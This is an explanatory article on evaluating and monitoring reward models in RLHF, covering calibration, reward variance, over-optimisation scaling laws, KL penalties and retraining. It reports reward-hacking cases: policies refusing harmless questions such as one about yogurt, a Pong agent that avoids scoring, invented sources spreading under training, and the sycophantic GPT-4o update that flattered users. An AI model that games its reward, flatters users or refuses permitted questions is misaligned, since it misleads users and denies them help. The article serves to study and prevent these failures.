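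| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model does worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style outweighs correctness in its scores. It trails the third model by 9 points on RewardBench 2 but by 44 on the hard pairs. The best model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, loses only 4 points between the easy and hard pairs, so the method does not always produce this weakness.

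### Calibration

To test calibration, engineers group held-out pairs by the probability the model gave to the higher-scoring answer and check how often people chose that answer. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 for 60 pairs, and people chose the higher-scoring answer in 45 of them (75%). For another 40 pairs it gives 0.6, and people chose the higher-scoring answer in 24 (60%). The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

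A reward model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell successes from failures. If 30% of attempts at a task succeed, a model that gives every attempt a 0.3 chance of success has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Engineers therefore also measure the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A model that gives every attempt the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

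The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 test the spacing of a reward model's scores without using probabilities. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "indigo" 1.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5, with the other correct answers between "red" and "indigo". Every correct answer scores above "brown", but the gap between "red" and "indigo" is six times the gap between "indigo" and "brown". A policy trained on these scores would learn mainly to say "red". The benchmark gives credit for scoring correct answers above wrong ones, and further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

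### Picking the best of several outputs

In best-of-$N$ selection, the policy produces $N$ outputs, the reward model picks one, and a program or a person checks the pick. This tests the reward model on the policy's own outputs without any policy training, but it can miss rare flaws when $N$ is small. If the policy invents a source in 0.1% of its answers, a set of 16 contains such an answer only 1.6% of the time, compared with 63% for a set of 1,000.

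*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models that were about equally good at selection but led to opposite results in policy training. Like the SWE-Gym model of Pan and colleagues, both scored a software agent's attempt to fix a bug by the predicted probability that the fix worked. Selecting attempts with model A improved the share of problems solved by 4.7%, and using model B improved it by 4.5%. When each model served as the reward, the policy trained on A improved smoothly, while training on B became unstable and collapsed.

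A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its ECE was about a third of B's. B often gave low scores to working fixes and high scores to failed ones. This didn't show up in selection, which depends only on which attempt ranks first, whereas policy training uses every attempt's score.

A later experiment gave similar results on other coding tests. With the final version of SWE-RM as the only reward, the policy scored 31.3 on Terminal Bench and 20.4 on SWE-Bench Live. With a poorly calibrated reward model that was about as good at selection, it scored 15.0 and 12.0.

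Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to both the weak separation and the poor calibration, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Their final policy-training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so an error that raises every attempt's score by the same amount would cancel out. The AUC is calculated across attempts at 500 different problems, so a model can raise it by recognising easy problems. An AUC calculated within each problem would be closer to the comparisons used in policy training.

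Another of their tests shows that selection can reveal little about a reward model's calibration. They trained five reward models, each on a different mix of successful and failed attempts. For one policy, picking the best of 32 attempts solved between 69.4% and 71.8% of the problems with each model, while the ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541.

Trying several values of $N$ makes the test more informative. With reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, results could get worse as $N$ grew, because a single failed attempt with a very high score can be picked over successful ones. Such a decline is a warning, since policy training searches even more widely.

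### Tests for agents

For simulated agents, researchers sometimes know the true reward and can measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing raw values would mislead, since two reward functions can differ at every step and still favour the same policies. An agent might, for example, earn a bonus for approaching its goal and lose the same bonus when it moves away. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, first removes differences of this kind. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is

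$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. Like held-out loss, the distance is an average over a chosen set of behaviour, so it can miss errors in behaviour that only a trained policy would produce.

When the true reward exists only in people's heads, EPIC cannot be calculated. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore use a measure that needs only human comparisons. If the reward function agrees with the person on $P$ pairs and disagrees on $Q$, the coefficient is

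$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

where $X$ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties and $Y$ those that only the person ties. It runs from −1 to 1. With 80 agreements, 20 disagreements and no ties, it is 0.6. Without ties, the coefficient always equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1, so it has the same blind spots as accuracy.

The coefficient can still be useful. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total reward of each clip in the comparisons, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and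 20 points. The participants were also tuning a formula by hand, which leaves less room for hidden errors than a neural network does.

The researchers then turned the coefficient into a training loss by replacing each agreement or disagreement with $\tanh(\alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. Since $\tanh(\alpha\Delta) = 2\sigma(2\alpha\Delta) - 1$, training with this loss maximises the average probability of the labels instead of their average log-probability. Random labelling mistakes then affect training less. Reward models trained this way matched or beat ones trained with cross-entropy on three simulated tasks. However, the size of a reward difference no longer reflects how often people agree.

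### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still work poorly for training a policy if it gives the policy's usual outputs nearly the same score. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and −1, in the correct order, but separates A and B by only 0.01. A second model scores them 1, −1 and 0, which wrongly places C above B but separates A and B by 2.

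A policy-gradient method pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. For A, the push is $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$ with the first reward model and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ with the second. The second model, though less accurate, therefore moves the policy towards A, the best answer, 200 times as fast. Putting both models' scores on the same overall scale would barely narrow this gap, because most of the first model's range separates C from the other answers.

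Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's own outputs for a prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, however accurate the reward model is. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Some algorithms, including the usual form of GRPO, divide the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which should weaken the effect.

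The experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. In addition to five trained reward models, the researchers made one that kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together. Its accuracy was 100% and its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the trained models. Training a policy with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models also raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256.

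After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 on the public pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations are due in large part to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and the experiment included only a handful of reward models. The results are good evidence that variance matters, but not that accuracy is harmful.

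### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. In its example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and bad ones have −1.

Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 60% and a single bad one 39%. The average true reward is 0.10. The table shows the push on each answer, which is again its probability times the gap between its score and the average score.

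| Scores used in training | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.009 up | 0.420 up | 0.429 down |
| Bad answer gets −0.5 (benign) | 0.007 up | 0.303 up | 0.310 down |
| Mediocre answer gets −1 (beneficial) | 0.020 up | 0.012 down | 0.008 down |
| Bad answer gets 0.9 (harmful) | 0.002 up | 0.025 down | 0.023 up |

With the true rewards, training pushes up the mediocre answer 47 times as strongly as the best one, because the mediocre answer is much more common. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer at first becomes rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay stuck near the mediocre answer arbitrarily long if the best one starts rare enough. Scoring the mediocre answer −1 is a large error, but the best answer is then the only one that training pushes up.

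The benign error changes little because the bad answer's score is still below average. In the harmful case, the bad answer still scores lower than the best one, so a policy that trained for long enough would learn to give the best answer. Until then, it becomes more likely to give the bad answer. An error that gave the bad answer the highest score would be more harmful, since further training would make the policy worse.

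According to Shang and colleagues, errors on outputs that the policy almost never gives are also benign for a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer the output has to be. This is compatible with the rise in invented sources described above, from 0.1% of answers to 96%, because the 96% is the share that training would eventually reach with no limit on its length.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues saw the same problem in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two conditions, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave it half a point for each condition met. When the model already met one condition much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both conditions let it learn both. When the two conditions were about equally likely to be met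 at the start, either reward tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

### How well does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust ranking accuracy. Their *harm-aware accuracy* counts an example as correct if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\ \bar V\},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar V$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. If the preferred answer scores 0.2, a rejected one 0.5 and the policy's answers average 0.8, ordinary accuracy records a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would push the rejected answer down anyway. The measure could be too forgiving if the test answers come from much weaker models than the policy, since nearly all of them would then score below its average.

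To compare the two measures, the researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. For each language model, they calculated the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and led to a better choice of reward model, but every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative.

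With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29, so a value of 0.4 for a single language model could easily be chance. The advantage of the harm-aware version is more convincing because it mostly held across language models, on a second dataset and with a different true reward. Using a reward model as the truth is a weakness because it may make the same mistakes as the models under test, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

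Accuracy is a better predictor of how well a reward model selects among outputs than of how well it trains a policy. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers from a 13-billion-parameter model's outputs on coding and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-$N$ results. Accuracy predicts selection because a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly always picks the best one, however close the scores are.

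The evidence for policy training is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. This may be partly because top models differ little in accuracy, so other properties determine the outcome. That cannot explain the weak correlations Shang and colleagues found, because they chose reward models with a wide range of scores.

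Low accuracy is still a good reason to reject a reward model. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance. Policies trained on it had the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to change less in reaching a given level of true reward, which reduces the risk of side effects.

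The best choice among the reward models that pass depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one differed between language models. Malik and colleagues found that policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, so the top model on a leaderboard may be the wrong choice. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the prompts planned for policy training predicted the results markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Sampling answers from the policy to calculate the harm-aware version took little computing time compared with a training run.

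## What should be watched while the policy trains, and when should the reward model be retrained?

Engineers usually freeze the reward model before policy training starts, so its parameters and held-out loss stay the same. Its scores can still become less reliable because the policy keeps producing new behaviour for it to score. Over-optimisation happens when the score rises while the true reward falls.

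Overfitting happens earlier, while the reward model trains, and shows up as a rising held-out loss. But a policy can over-optimise a reward model that has not overfitted. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, and the starting policy writes between 50 and 200 words. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer ranks every pair from this policy correctly, including the held-out pairs. A policy trained on its scores will keep lengthening its answers past 300 words.

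More labels on the starting policy's answers would not help. When a reward model cannot match people's judgements exactly, the parameters that best fit those answers generally differ from the ones that best fit a later policy's answers, even with unlimited labels (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### How far has the policy moved?

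The usual measure of the distance between the current policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

For each answer the current policy gives, the logarithm measures how much more likely that answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the current and starting policies are identical. If the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often and the current one gives A 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. In the earlier example of invented sources, raising their share from 0.1% of answers to 13% requires a KL divergence of 0.5, and raising it to 96% requires 6.4.

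KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is good. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers, a policy that always shows it but is otherwise the same has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$. A divergence of 3 is enough to turn a behaviour seen in 5% of answers into one seen in all of them. Harmless changes in wording could produce the same divergence.

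### A simulated human

Seeing when over-optimisation starts requires measuring the true reward throughout policy training, which would take a huge number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and held out the rest. They then optimised answers against each small model, using reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ selection, and took the large model's score as the true reward.

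The true reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The starting policy has a true reward of zero, and one unit of true reward is one standard deviation of the large model's scores. A larger $\alpha$ makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. The two methods have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

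For best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and it then accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The next table shows the shape of the reinforcement-learning curve for the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. In it, the reward model's own score rises by 1.2 per unit of $d$, an assumption based on Gao and colleagues' finding that this score eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

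| KL divergence | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 14.7 | −0.03 |

The true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which here means a KL divergence of 20. It returns to its starting level at 7.4 times that divergence, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a true reward that peaked after 1,000 steps would return to its starting level after about 2,700.

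Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 41 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

More labels also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the true reward, while four times as many labels improved it substantially. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same held-out loss were equally robust, whether they reached it through size or data.

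A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to produce the same gains and losses, so a safe divergence limit for one method does not apply to the other.

The simulated human never made careless mistakes, and the small reward models may have shared some of its errors. The experiment also could not show what happens when people's labels differ from what they want.

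### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the scores cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. The other point is noise, but choosing higher-scoring answers still raises the true reward on average.

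Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to behaviour outside the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops holding. In related experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is better treated as a symptom than as the whole cause.

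In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) saw the true reward decline severely with much smaller, openly available models. After one round of reward-model and policy training, it fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

The effect of the number of labels is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no explicit law for its effect. Engineers therefore cannot put the size of their dataset into the 2022 formulas to calculate a safe divergence.

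### The KL penalty and early stopping

Most policy training subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score, so the policy maximises the average of

$$r(y) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If the policy has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, set $\tau$ to 0.2, which would take 0.46 off the answer's reward. Wolf and colleagues set it to 0.0001, which would take off only 0.00023, so their policies could move very far. The right $\tau$ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score halves the penalty's effect relative to the scores. Some programs adjust $\tau$ during training, raising it when the KL divergence exceeds a target and lowering it when the divergence falls below the target.

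Early stopping also limits how far the policy moves, by ending the run or going back to an earlier saved version. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty still has the practical advantage of limiting the policy's movement between checks.

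Both methods need a limit, which cannot be set from the reward model's score. The limit can be approximate. In the worked example, stopping anywhere between a divergence of 10 and 40 keeps at least 92% of the highest possible true reward.

Engineers can also reduce the time a policy trains on a reward it could exploit. For this reason, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, put RLHF last when they trained an Amazon language model in eight stages. They first ran mathematics and coding, where programs check the answers. They report no direct test of whether this order reduced over-optimisation.

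### What to monitor

No single measurement catches every failure, so engineers need several that fail in different ways.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | A policy that is not learning, or a sudden jump from a new exploit | Over-optimisation, since the score rises either way |
| Independent reward model's score | Errors specific to the reward model used in training | Errors that both models share |
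| Fresh human comparisons | A fall in quality that people notice | Rare flaws, and flaws that people like |
| Length, refusals and repetition | Known shortcuts | Shortcuts nobody thought to count |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Behaviour unlike the labelled data | Errors that all the models learned |

An independent reward model should ideally have different training data and a different starting network from the reward model used to train the policy. It also must not be used in training itself. If engineers repeatedly choose the policy version it scores highest, they begin to optimise against it as well.

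Average scores can hide problems among the highest-scoring answers, which strongly influence policy training. Every 300 training steps, Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of reward model scores and true rewards on 2,000 unseen prompts. As the policy moved far from its starting point, the two distributions diverged in a way that the averages alone did not show.

Human comparisons are most useful when engineers check them against the reward model's predictions. For each prompt, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy. If the reward model gives the new answers an average 85% chance of winning but people choose them only 60% of the time, it overestimates the improvement. It is a clear warning if this gap widens from one saved version of the policy to the next.

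Detecting a small decline in win rate takes many comparisons. If the win rate falls from 60% to 55% between two versions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points with 400 comparisons per version, and about 1.8 with 1,500.

A program can log answer length, refusals and repeated phrases for every batch, because measuring them takes almost no computing time. Reading the highest-scoring answers helps to find patterns that nobody has thought to count. If an ensemble of reward models already exists, the spread of its scores is also easy to log. An answer with scores of 4, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, but it is more important to check because its scores differ more.

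Testing the policy on other skills can reveal side effects. During Rufus-Air's RLHF stage, its creative writing score rose from 38.6 to 53.0, while its score on Seal-0, a web search test, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. A drop that small could be due to chance, but Chang and colleagues note that later training stages can undo earlier gains because they change the same parameters.

### A Pong agent that did not score

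In one of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

A program had supplied the labels from the game's real score, so human error did not cause the problem. The labels covered only early play, and the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. Because the set of labels was fixed, it could not correct this when the policy changed.

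A clip of one or two seconds probably would not have shown the problem, because a clip from an endless volley looks like ordinary play. Watching a whole game or logging hits per point would have shown it. People training agents should therefore check complete episodes as well as the short segments used for labeling.

### A reward for refusing harmless questions

Lee and colleagues trained language models to balance several goals, including harmlessness and helpfulness, then scored their answers with reward models that were not used in training. On a public Anthropic dataset, policies given a high weight for harmlessness had learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while the independent one gave them low scores.

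The problem affected every training method in the comparison, but it did not appear on a second dataset, BeaverTails, where the questions really were harmful and refusing was correct. A reward model tested only on harmful questions could therefore look reliable even if it had the problem.

Comparing the harmlessness and helpfulness models before training would not have identified the faulty case, because on answers from the starting policy the two models ranked only 26% of pairs in the same order on each dataset. Independent scores for the same goal were more informative. When one harmlessness model rewards a refusal that another penalises, at least one of them is probably wrong. Lee and colleagues found the fault only after training and did not retrain the reward model, so their study does not show how well a correction would have worked.

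### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

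OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

Specific tests could have prevented this, such as asking the same question twice with the user stating opposite opinions and checking whether the answer changes. More ratings of the same kind probably would not have, because people often like answers that agree with them. The case also shows why engineers should take an expert's unease seriously even when average scores are good.

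### Collecting labels as the policy changes

The most direct remedy for over-optimisation is to label the current policy's behaviour and train the reward model on the new labels. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, gradually reducing the rate of labelling. Their schedule allots as many labels to the period between 1 million and 2 million steps as to the period between 10 million and 20 million. The reward model therefore receives many labels early, when it has had the least training data, and still gets some later as the policy behaves in new ways.

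People did not follow the labelling schedule exactly, and progress on the Hopper task was irregular because one contractor deviated from it. Uneven labelling may also have hurt the Atari results by concentrating labels on a narrow range of situations.

The Atari reward models trained on only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 were no longer used, including all 500 from random play. The reward model may forget what it learned from the discarded labels, which matters if the policy returns to its old behaviour.

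Language-model developers more often work in rounds, each with new labels, a new reward model and another period of policy training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final true reward is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

In the worked example, a policy that moves a total distance of $d = 10$ ends at 0.79 after one round, 3.56 after two and 6.33 after four. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the starting one, and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, since it puts no limit on the improvement from more rounds.

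### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of labelling. In each round, a model with 7 billion parameters simulated a human and labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

They compared three sets of training data for the reward model: only the newest labels, an equally large mixture of old and new labels, and all the labels so far. Using all the labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The mixture did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the advantage probably came from having more data. However, training the reward model on all the labels takes longer each round.

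This seems to conflict with the 2017 decision to discard old labels, but the policies were trained differently. In the 2017 study, the policy kept training without being reset. When Wolf and colleagues compared the sets of labels, they reset the policy to its starting point before each round, so it went through its early behaviour again and the old labels remained relevant.

Restarting the policy from its initial parameters was also the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, the policy could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had become less varied, which left less to learn from. Starting from a blend of the old and new parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

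After four rounds, the reward model's score was much closer to the true reward than after one, but a small amount of over-optimisation remained with every method. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. The models were tiny by present standards and a program produced the labels, so the number of worthwhile rounds could differ for a large model with human labels.

### Reweighting old labels

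When new labels are too expensive, engineers can make better use of the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_0(\text{preferred})} \times \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})},$$

and it multiplies the pair's usual cross-entropy loss. If the preferred answer has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the weight is 1.5. With enough labels, this makes the reward model fit the current policy's answers as well as it can.

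The weights can become extreme because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A few pairs can then dominate the loss. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces this problem. For example, a power of 0.5 changes a weight of 100 to 10 and a weight of 0.01 to 0.1. However, the reward model then fits a compromise between the old policy's answers and the new one's.

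In principle, the reward model would need retraining after every change to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it only after a set number of policy updates, reweighting the old labels instead of collecting new ones. They report better results than standard RLHF on summarising and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot add information that the old labels lack. For example, if no labelled answer refuses a harmless question, the reward model cannot learn that such refusals are bad, however the labels are weighted.

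### When to retrain

Engineers can check the reward model each time the KL divergence passes a chosen value. A fixed schedule is easy to plan, but the number of training steps is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. At each check, people compare pairs of the current policy's answers, and the engineers measure the reward model's loss on these pairs before using them for training.

A higher loss on new pairs than on the original held-out set can mean either that the reward model is less accurate or that the pairs are harder to judge. Having several people label the same pairs helps to show which. If people agree with each other as often as before but the reward model agrees with them less often, the model needs retraining. If people disagree with each other more, extra labels on these pairs may add little.

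A drop in the independent score or a strange new behaviour is a reason to pause policy training at once. The engineers can label examples of the behaviour, retrain the reward model and check that it scores them correctly. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest restarting the policy from a version saved before the problem appeared, because a better reward model often failed to repair a policy that had already gone wrong.
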